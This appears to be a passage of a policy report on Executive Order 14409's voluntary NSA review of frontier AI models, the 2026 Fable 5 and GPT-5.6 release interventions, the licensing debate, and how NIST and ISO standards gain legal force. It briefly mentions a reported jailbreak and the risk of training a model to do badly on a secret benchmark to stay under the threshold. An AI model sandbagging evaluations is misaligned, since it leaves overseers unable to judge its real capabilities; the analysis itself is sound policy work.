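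A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold on the benchmark. The departments develop the benchmark together, but the NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. The order refers to "such a determination", which could mean choosing the threshold or designating a particular model. The director probably makes both decisions, since the order gives neither to anyone else.

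Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms about confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The developer and the government jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

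The order limits the government's early access to the 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as a period before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does. The public may get it the same day as the partners or months later.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as a source of power to license releases, but the disclaimer does not forbid them to use another law for that purpose. Section 5 preserves departments' existing statutory powers. It also provides that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials simply for ignoring the disclaimer.

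### A model that passes the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to release Model X in spring 2027. The dates below are invented, but the sequence of steps follows Executive Order 14409.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the order fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether Model X is covered and lets officials test it | Nothing; the developer decides whether and when to ask |
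| 25 January | The NSA's director designates Model X a covered frontier model | Who decides, but no deadline |
| 1 February | The government's access period begins | A maximum of 30 days |
| 3 March | Trusted partners receive Model X | The developer and the government choose them together |
| 31 March | The developer releases Model X to the public | Nothing |

The developer waits 51 days from its first approach to the government until the first partner gets the model, although the order mentions only 30. The NSA must test a model before designating it, and the order does not make clear whether testing counts towards the 30-day limit. A developer could save time by asking earlier, while still working on the model, but officials would then be judging a version that won't be released and may be weaker than the final one. At a meeting in August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share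 versions as close to release as possible. Testing these versions gives more accurate results, but it leaves less time to fix a problem and makes any delay more expensive.

Suppose that on 20 February the testers find that Model X can take over a water company's control systems without human help. They can tell the developer, suggest water companies as trusted partners, and warn defenders through a clearinghouse, also created by the order, that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But the order gives them no way to postpone the 31 March release, and the review has no further step if the developer keeps to that date.

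Even without that power, the review could help. A few weeks of early access might let the makers of widely used software find and fix flaws that Model X would otherwise reveal to criminals. The benefit depends on how quickly their customers install the fixes, and small hospitals and utilities are often slow to do so.

### A framework that only participants may read

The departments had to turn this outline into detailed terms. On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies, including Nvidia. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while smaller laboratories complained of being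 excluded.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. If the account is accurate, this definition may be broader than the one in the order, which bases the designation on cyber capabilities alone.

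During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it, and log who did. These precautions address a concern the Congressional Research Service raised in July, that a government store of sensitive model details would attract hackers. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review instead of a single office. This adds expertise but makes it harder for a developer to know whose opinion matters.

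The reported exclusion of open models is the largest gap in the review. A company can switch off access to a closed model if someone misuses it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a review before release would be more useful for open models. There are practical reasons for leaving them out. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review, and a scheme that covered only American open models might slow their developers down while competitors carried on. Still, an American developer could apparently avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which is the riskier way to release a model with dangerous abilities.

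The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. In early August, three people familiar with the discussions said there was no plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments. The question of foreign governments matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models jointly with CAISI.

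CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government produced 132 pages. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, wrote on 15 September that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the National Cyber Director's office had declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group. As of 4 December there was no report that the White House had published the framework.

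### What officials did before the framework existed

The two best-known federal interventions in model releases took place in June 2026, after Trump signed the order but before the departments had finished the framework. Both show how officials acted when a model worried them, but neither was part of the new review.

#### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use, on 9 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from Americans too, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

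The Commerce Department could cite a legal basis for its decision. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence institute, quotes the government's concern about "emerging and foundational technologies", a category from export-control law. It also mentions a dispute over a jailbreak that Amazon had apparently reported and that adversaries might exploit. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. It added that because the government already had a bad relationship with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

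Anthropic complied and worked with officials to strengthen the models' security. DW reported that the restrictions eased in the week before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, so the suspension lasted roughly two and a half to three weeks.

The episode is a good argument for some kind of framework. If officials had examined Fable 5 for a month before its launch, they might have found the jailbreak while only testers were using the model. Anthropic could then have fixed it without cutting off its customers. The order did not rule out such a review in June, but the departments had barely begun to design the process.

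#### GPT-5.6

On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the "chaotic" ban on foreign users might preview how the administration would regulate AI. The next intervention came within ten days and was a request rather than an order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios mentions no statute behind the request, and neither office has a general power to stop a product launch.

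OpenAI agreed but said publicly that it was reluctant. On 26 June it released the model as a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), it called this a "short-term step" that would lead to wider availability within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that everyone would get the model on 9 July, so the preview lasted 13 days.

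Accounts differ on who chose the customers for the preview. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* describes a plan for officials to approve access customer by customer, which Altman had reportedly explained to employees. In July Axios still described the first users as "government-approved entities". OpenAI's announcement refers more cautiously to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI could have shared the list without giving officials a veto. No public document settles which account is right, but even if OpenAI only shared the names, it would have had good reason to drop a customer the White House objected to.

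The preview was much like the trusted-partner stage in Executive Order 14409, for which the order sets no time limit. The government had already seen what GPT-5.6 could do before 26 June. Officials influenced how long the general public waited after the first outside users got access, and the 30-day maximum would not have limited that wait even if the framework had been in force.

By late July companies were sharing models early without any reported confrontation. On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to a Fortune (2026) report of 4 August. This could mean the process was becoming routine, or that companies had learned what might happen if they did not take part.

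### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues that the administration has built a licensing system without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system". In a longer article for the Center, he accepts that no single step created the system, but argues that together the steps let the President decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

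The White House rejects this description. When Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", pointed to the order's disclaimer, and described all the testing and meetings as voluntary.

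No rule required OpenAI to get approval before it released GPT-5.6, so the White House's position is largely correct as a statement of law, but it is hard to believe as an account of what happened. OpenAI had planned an open launch, officials asked it not to go ahead, and it waited until they had finished more tests. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of an Axios report that relied on an unnamed source.

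Conner's explanation of OpenAI's motives is less certain. He thinks the company gave way because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI might also have accepted a short delay because it shared some of the government's concern, or because it wanted a say in the design of the framework. Conner's case relies mainly on two episodes in a single month, before the framework existed. A clearer test would be whether a developer suffered for releasing a covered model despite an official objection.

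The review seems better described as an "informal veto" than a "licence". Licensing gives a company written permission to sell its product, or usually a right to reasons and an appeal if the government refuses. OpenAI received no such assurance in July, and officials could still have used export controls the following week. Anthropic's customers had been using Fable 5 for three days when it became unavailable. Developers therefore have less security than they would under a properly designed licensing law, which is why Transformer called the arrangement the "worst version" of a licensing regime.

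Conner objects to a president restricting models in secret and alone, not to the government having the power to restrict them. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. In one of his examples, the White House makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anyone has planned this, but the order's text would not clearly prevent it, because it sets no criteria for partners beyond the order's general aims. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

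### What happens if a developer refuses

A developer that withheld Model X from the government would not break any law or owe a fine. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the order's likely weaknesses, along with criteria that may be too narrow and a review that may be too short to find the risks. But the developer would have to consider what else the government could do to it.

The Commerce Department could issue an export-control directive, as it did with Fable 5. Agencies could stop buying the company's products. The Pentagon could try to label the company a "supply chain risk", a label it has been fighting in court to apply to Anthropic in a separate dispute. A large developer has foreign users, and often foreign employees and government customers, so these measures could hurt it far more than a month's delay would, and an official who asks for a delay does not need to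 mention them.

#### Whether a court could review a request

Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory review system without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. This is probably right, because the Supreme Court has recently required clear authority from Congress for major new powers. But when officials make a request by telephone instead of writing a rule, a developer has no rule to challenge.

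Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually challenge only a "final agency action". The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine legal rights or duties or have legal consequences. A request that the company is legally free to refuse will usually fail the second condition. A formal directive such as the one to Anthropic has legal consequences, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from review under the Act. A company can still argue that those decisions violate the Constitution.

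The First Amendment offers another basis for a lawsuit, because judges have long recognised that officials can censor speech without formally banning it. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked the distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer later visited to ask what he had done. The distributor stopped selling the books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court rejected the state's claim that the commission had only given advice. It held that the distributor had not complied voluntarily in any real sense and that the scheme was unconstitutional.

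The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress its speech. Judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

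OpenAI would have had a mixed case over GPT-5.6 under these tests. No report describes an explicit threat, and the two White House offices that made the request do not regulate software releases. But Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's models less than two weeks before, and a judge might decide that Lutnick did not need to make a threat explicit. However, OpenAI said publicly that it was cooperating to reach a broader release sooner, and government lawyers would quote that statement as evidence that it chose freely.

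It is also unclear whether releasing a model counts as speech. Some courts have held that computer source code is protected expression because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, though a chatbot's output looks much more like speech. Even if the First Amendment applies, the government has a stronger justification for restricting a model over its ability to break into networks than for suppressing a political opinion. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would help a developer much more if officials had asked for changes to a model's political answers. Conner fears that officials might secretly demand such changes as a condition of release.

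Winning might not achieve much either. GPT-5.6's limited preview ended after 13 days, less time than most courts take to rule. A judge could forbid future threats, but damages would be hard to obtain. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue individual federal officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation. Customers who lost access would face another obstacle. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court dismissed a case brought by social media users because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions on their posts. The developer is therefore the party most likely to succeed in court, but it also has the most to lose by antagonising the government.

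### Who checks the NSA

The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other part of the government, which is a good reason to involve it. But its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues that this leaves no qualified outsider able to catch mistakes. A developer would have reason to complain if the NSA wrongly designated its model, but not if the NSA wrongly cleared a dangerous one, and nobody else would see the test.

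The NSA also has its own interest in the models, because it spies on foreign networks and a model that finds unknown software flaws would help with that. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. If an NSA team used Model X to find a valuable software flaw during the 30 days, it would have to choose between reporting the flaw for repair and keeping it for espionage. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models, but the public cannot check whether the framework addresses this conflict.

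Liu proposes that independent assessors test the models while the security agencies keep the final decision. She suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, and they have secure buildings, cleared staff and cybersecurity experience. Because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government already uses a similar division in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services, where assessors examine a service and federal officials decide whether to authorise it.

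These centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department sponsors the centres Liu names, and the NSA, which is part of the department, sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. Its researchers might hesitate to tell their main customer that its threshold is wrong. They could still find technical errors, such as a test that a model fails only because the testers set it up badly. Liu acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, and the added time would be awkward in a process that lasts a month. Her proposal would probably improve the quality of the tests more than the public's confidence in them.

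There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. If the questions were published, developers could train a model on them to raise its score, or train it to do badly so that it stayed below the threshold. Some tasks may rely on unpatched software flaws or show foreign governments which attack methods the NSA knows about. Even Tech Policy Press, which published an article criticizing the "secretive" framework, accepts that some technical detail should remain classified.

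These reasons apply much less to the framework. A developer could not cheat on a test by knowing how long the government may keep a model, which office answers questions or how to dispute a designation. Hackers might target the trusted partners if the government published their names, but it could publish only the criteria for choosing them. Liu wants NIST to publish these criteria, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The White House official who spoke to Axios on 3 August gave no security reason for withholding the document and said only that the administration was not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified.

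Secrecy also favours the companies that helped write the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw the framework in draft, while a smaller laboratory may not know whether its next model is likely to count as covered, or how many weeks to allow for a review. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold based on computing power or capability, which officials would update as models improve. Developers below the threshold would know they could plan a launch without waiting for the NSA, and officials would not have to reveal any questions from the classified test.

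## How a NIST document or technical standard becomes binding

NIST and the private standards bodies write technical rules for much of American industry, and they are the most likely to write any public threshold for frontier models. Companies are free to ignore most of what these bodies publish until a purchasing department, regulator, legislature or judge gives a document legal force, sometimes years after publication. AI documents could become binding in the same ways, but none of the main ones yet limits how capable or dangerous a frontier model may be, so making them binding now would not impose such a limit.

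### Methods, guidance, standards and regulations

A measurement method explains how to run a test and interpret the results. For a test in which an AI model tries to break into a simulated company network, the method might cover how many attempts to make and how to calculate the margin of error. NIST's AI 800-3 applied a family of statistical models to the results of 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks, and found that these statistical models often measure the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current techniques. The method helps an evaluator judge whether a three-point gap between two AI models' scores is real, but not whether either model is safe to release.

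Guidance recommends what to do. NIST might advise developers to run the break-in test before every release and to decide in advance which results would make them delay it. NIST usually publishes a draft and takes comments, but its own staff settle the final wording.

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical standard that members of a standards body negotiate and vote on in an open process. It might require ten attempts at the break-in and a written report, and a company that wanted to advertise that it met the standard could hire an auditor to check. The standard becomes binding only if a law, rule or contract makes it so, whereas a regulation binds companies from the start.

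Strict wording is a poor guide to whether a standard is legally binding. The word "shall" appears throughout international standards, but it means only that a company must meet a requirement to claim conformity.

### Who writes the standards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit organisation, coordinates the American standards system. It accredits the bodies that write standards but writes none itself, and it represents the United States in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One accredited body, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), works out the American position on AI standards. Its members, mostly companies, pay fees to take part. INCITS sends experts to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

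Each participating country has one vote in SC 42. To pass the main ballot, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. ISO's usual timetable allows three years from project approval to publication. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards, including one on the transparency of autonomous systems. Its voters are individuals or companies instead of countries, and a draft needs 75% approval.

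NIST has tasked CAISI with working with its colleagues to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The United States has one vote in SC 42, so it can dominate only by persuading other delegations and supplying many of the drafters. American companies employ most of those drafters, so the government's influence abroad depends partly on what these companies want.

#### The 1996 Act and Circular A-119

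The 1996 National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act requires an agency that needs a technical standard to use a private, voluntary consensus standard instead of writing its own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the President.

OMB set out the details in Circular A-119, which it last revised in 2016. A standards body qualifies if it is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows fair procedures, hears appeals and works by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. An agency may reject a standard it considers inadequate for its purpose. The circular also encourages federal staff to join standards committees.

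The Act applies to work that an agency already has the power to do. The FDA can recognise a private standard for software in medical devices because Congress gave it the power to regulate those devices. If SC 42 published a standard for frontier models, the Act would not give any agency the authority to impose it on developers.

### The main AI documents

The best-known American text is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the agency released on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. It organises an institution's work on AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers a bank's loan software as well as a frontier model. NIST is revising it. Under the AI Action Plan, the agency is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a note on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*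 (2023). Those deletions would change which harms the framework mentions but would not add a limit for any model.

NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), comes closer to addressing when a developer should hold a model back. The office that became CAISI issued this second draft in the last days of the Biden administration. "Dual-use" here refers to models that could help with attacks or weapons as well as ordinary work. The draft advises developers to estimate how someone might misuse a planned model, set their own limit on acceptable risk, measure the finished model, and release it only if the risk stays within that limit. Comments closed in March 2025, and NIST still called it a draft in October 2026.

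NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's purpose as the "voluntary adoption" of practices that make results valid, transparent and reproducible. The draft's recommendations concern the quality of the tests, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still report that a model is extremely good at hacking.

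CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme, not a single document, that aims to make agents secure and able to work with one another's systems. Related work at NIST deals with how a computer system can tell which agent is acting, and for whom. In October 2026 NIST published ten principles for this, such as giving agents only minimal, temporary access and keeping a record of their actions that the agents cannot alter. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that an earlier concept paper drew more than 600 responses and that a full practice guide is still to come.

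The control overlays have the shortest path to legal force, at least within the government. Federal agencies must already protect their own computer systems with controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. An overlay selects and adapts those controls for a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, from chatbots to groups of agents, including one for developers. The overlays are meant to protect information and systems, for instance by preventing the theft of model weights, but protecting the weights does not stop a developer from selling a model that writes malware.

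ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, is a true consensus standard and the only one of these texts with an established system of certification. It requires an organisation to manage AI by having a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting failures. Certification is a form of conformity assessment, a general term that also covers testing, inspection and audit against a standard. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. An auditor can issue one without testing whether the company's model can break into a computer system, because the certificate covers only how the company manages AI.

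| Text | Latest known status | Pass or fail line for a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 in use; revision in progress | No; each organisation decides how much risk to accept |
| AI 800-1, misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | No; each developer sets its own limit |
| AI 800-2, benchmark evaluation | First draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | No; advice on running and reporting tests |
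| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Under way; related practice guide unfinished | No; work on security and compatibility |
| Control overlays | Concept paper (2025) and one outline (January 2026) | No; security controls for systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published; companies can obtain certificates | No; a company passes or fails on its management |

NIST issued more drafts in November 2026. One (NIST, 2026) provides a common vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, particularly agents. Another, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift, which is how much more successful people are at a task when a model helps them. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Better measurements of uplift would help whoever sets limits on biological or chemical assistance, since a model's help matters less if a search engine would have helped just as much.

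The lack of a pass mark is partly deliberate. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, excluded the interpretation of results from its best-practice document in July. Institutes from several countries can agree much more easily on how to count a model's successful attacks than on how many are too many. NIST has another reason for caution, because a federal limit on releases would be hard to reconcile with CAISI's declared priorities. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI throughout the economy first among them.

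### How a voluntary text gains legal force

#### Incorporation by reference

An agency can make an outside document binding by citing it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. Congress can do the same in a statute. Toy makers followed the safety standard ASTM F963 voluntarily until Congress made it mandatory in the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008. The standard sets a numerical limit on the strength of loose magnets small enough for a child to swallow. A laboratory can measure the magnet, and a company may not sell the toy if the magnet fails.

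Agencies normally must cite a particular edition of a standard and make sure the people affected can obtain it. A later edition has no force until the agency amends its rule. Congress made an exception for toys, where a new edition takes effect automatically unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects.

An agency that made the AI Risk Management Framework binding would struggle to enforce it, even with the necessary statute, because the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. A company accused of breaking the rule could reply that it had considered the danger and accepted it. The agency might be able to punish a developer for keeping no records, but probably not for making a reckless decision that it had documented well.

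#### State laws

States have mostly rewarded companies for following standards rather than requiring them to. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they follow a recognised security programme, such as one based on NIST's cybersecurity framework.

Texas applied a similar idea to AI in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, the law bans developing AI systems with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with the generative-AI version of NIST's framework or another recognised framework. The law refers to the most recent version of NIST's text, so the White House can change the conditions of this defence by having NIST rewrite the text, without a vote by Texas legislators.

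The 2024 text of Colorado's AI Act offered a comparable defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The legislature reopened the act before it took effect, so that text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to companies' current duties.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is more relevant to the largest developers. They must publish a safety framework and explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. They must then follow the framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes that it will test models as AI 800-2 recommends, California can enforce that promise, although NIST's advice remains voluntary and the developer can avoid this by promising less.

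California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but officials may designate a federal law, rule or guidance document as an alternative if its reporting standards are at least as strict. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary federal practices that include notifying the government of incidents. These could serve as the alternative only if California judged them at least as strict as its own law. Congress could still displace all these state provisions.

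#### Evidence of reasonable care

A court can also give weight to a document that no legislature has adopted. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard helps a judge or jury decide what a careful company would have done. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, for example, applies the agency's cybersecurity framework to AI. The profile is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* warns that it could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs.

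Following common practice does not always protect a defendant from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer might likewise lose a case after doing everything that other developers do.

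If criminals used a new model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could argue that the developer skipped tests that NIST recommends in AI 800-1. The developer would reply that AI 800-1 is an unfinished draft and that the criminals, not the missing tests, caused the damage. The hospital might win compensation, but only long after the attack. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test carefully, but it does not allow anyone to stop a particular release.

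### SP 800-171, from guidance to certification

Contracts have given NIST guidance more force than lawsuits have. The clearest precedent comes from the Defense Department, whose contractors hold large amounts of sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings of weapons. In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a list of security requirements for the computers that hold this information. Contractors must, for example, limit who can log in, require a second proof of identity and keep records of what users do. NIST wrote the list so that agencies could put it into their contracts, and the Defense Department did so within three months.

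| Date | Step | Effect on contractors |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | None by itself |
| August 2015 | The Defense Department cites it in a contract clause | Those holding covered information must agree to follow it |
| 31 December 2017 | The department's deadline for compliance | They should meet the requirements in full |
| 30 November 2020 | A new rule on assessments takes effect | They must score themselves and file the result |
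| 16 December 2024 | The rule creating the certification programme takes effect | They learn the levels and pass marks |
| 10 November 2025 | The department starts adding certification terms to contracts | Many must assess themselves before winning a contract |
| 10 November 2026 | Scheduled start of the second phase | Many need a certificate from an independent assessor |
| 10 November 2028 | Scheduled end of the transition | The terms apply to all relevant contracts |

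For the first few years the department largely took contractors at their word. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently meeting the requirements. The department responded with a scoring system. A contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and loses one, three or five points for each it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

The department then created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels. At the middle level, which covers most of the information that SP 800-171 protects, a contractor must meet all 110 requirements. A contractor that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional pass if its gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. Depending on the contract, the contractor assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor every three years. The department estimated that an independent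 assessment would cost a small company roughly $100,000.

NIST wrote the 110 requirements, but the Defense Department chose the scoring system and the pass mark of 88. The department had a contract to enforce and could decide how much risk to its own information to tolerate. A similar division could work for frontier models. NIST would describe how to test a model for hacking ability, and the agency buying the model would decide what result to accept.

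#### Liability for a false score

A contractor that lies about its security can lose its contract and also be sued under the False Claims Act of 1863. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. An employee who exposes the fraud by suing on the government's behalf usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, so a company's own engineers, as well as federal auditors, may expose it.

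MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant hired by the company told it the score was −142. The company did not correct its report until June 2023, three months after receiving a federal subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

If MORSECORP had reported its score of −142 honestly, it might have lost business, but it would not have made a false statement. The Act would work the same way with AI evaluations. A developer that hid a bad test result and then sold the model to the government could owe a large sum. If it disclosed the result, it could release the model unless its contract or another law prevented it. The Act would not apply to a developer with no federal customers, because that developer would have no claim for government payment.

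The precedent also suggests that making a standard binding can take a long time. More than eleven years passed between NIST's publication and the date set for the wider use of independent assessors. NIST issued a new edition of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Defense Department told contractors to keep following the previous one so that the requirements would not change while they prepared. Relying on older guidance did little harm in this case, because asking users for a second proof of identity was good advice in 2015 and still is, but a hacking test from 2015 would be almost useless for evaluating a current model.

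### Why frontier tests are hard to standardise

Models can start scoring close to the maximum on a test before a committee has finished discussing it. Researchers published GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in November 2023, when the best version of GPT-4 they tested answered 39% correctly. By April 2026, every model in CAISI's DeepSeek comparison scored close to 90% or higher on the hardest part of the set. When most models score that high, evaluators can no longer use the test to tell a strong model from a much stronger one.

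Saturation is also a problem if the score is a legal limit. Suppose Congress banned the release of models that solve more than half of a certain set of hacking tasks, intending to catch one unusually dangerous model. Two years later, every new model might exceed the limit, including many that give criminals nothing beyond what they can already download. Officials would have to block all of them or raise the limit, and companies would press hard for a higher limit.

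The way testers set up a model had only a small effect on GLM-5.2's scores, but the effect can be much larger. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the test, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The two organisations used different versions of the model and of the problem set, and OpenAI probably let the model use more computing power. Both figures may have been correct, but if the law had set a limit of 15%, whether o3 complied would have depended on which result was used.

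A standard could prescribe every test setting. Scores would then be comparable, but they would measure what the model does with the prescribed tools, and an attacker could use better ones. Testers could instead search for the settings that bring out a model's full ability. That shows the danger more realistically, but two competent teams may get different results.

Evaluators also have to decide what to measure. Princeton University researchers urged NIST to make reliability a main objective in AI 800-2, arguing that accuracy alone is not enough. This is sound advice for a hospital that wants the same correct answer every time, but in hacking, an occasional success may be what matters. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attack attempts, which would be enough for an attacker who could keep trying. A standard that rewarded reliability could make such a model look less dangerous than it is.

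The tests that matter most for frontier risk are harder to standardise. In its July document, NAAIMES left out tests in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards and tests of agents carrying out long tasks. It noted that agents raise extra problems, such as how to set up their tools and the isolated computer they run on. But a model that can break into a network would probably do so as an agent, after someone had got around its safeguards.

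Reaching consensus also takes time. A committee that began a normal three-year ISO project in December 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models, would be publishing its standard now. Its members could have written useful rules on keeping records or reporting uncertainty, but they could not have foreseen which hacking tasks would be hard in 2026.

#### Attempts to find a more durable measure

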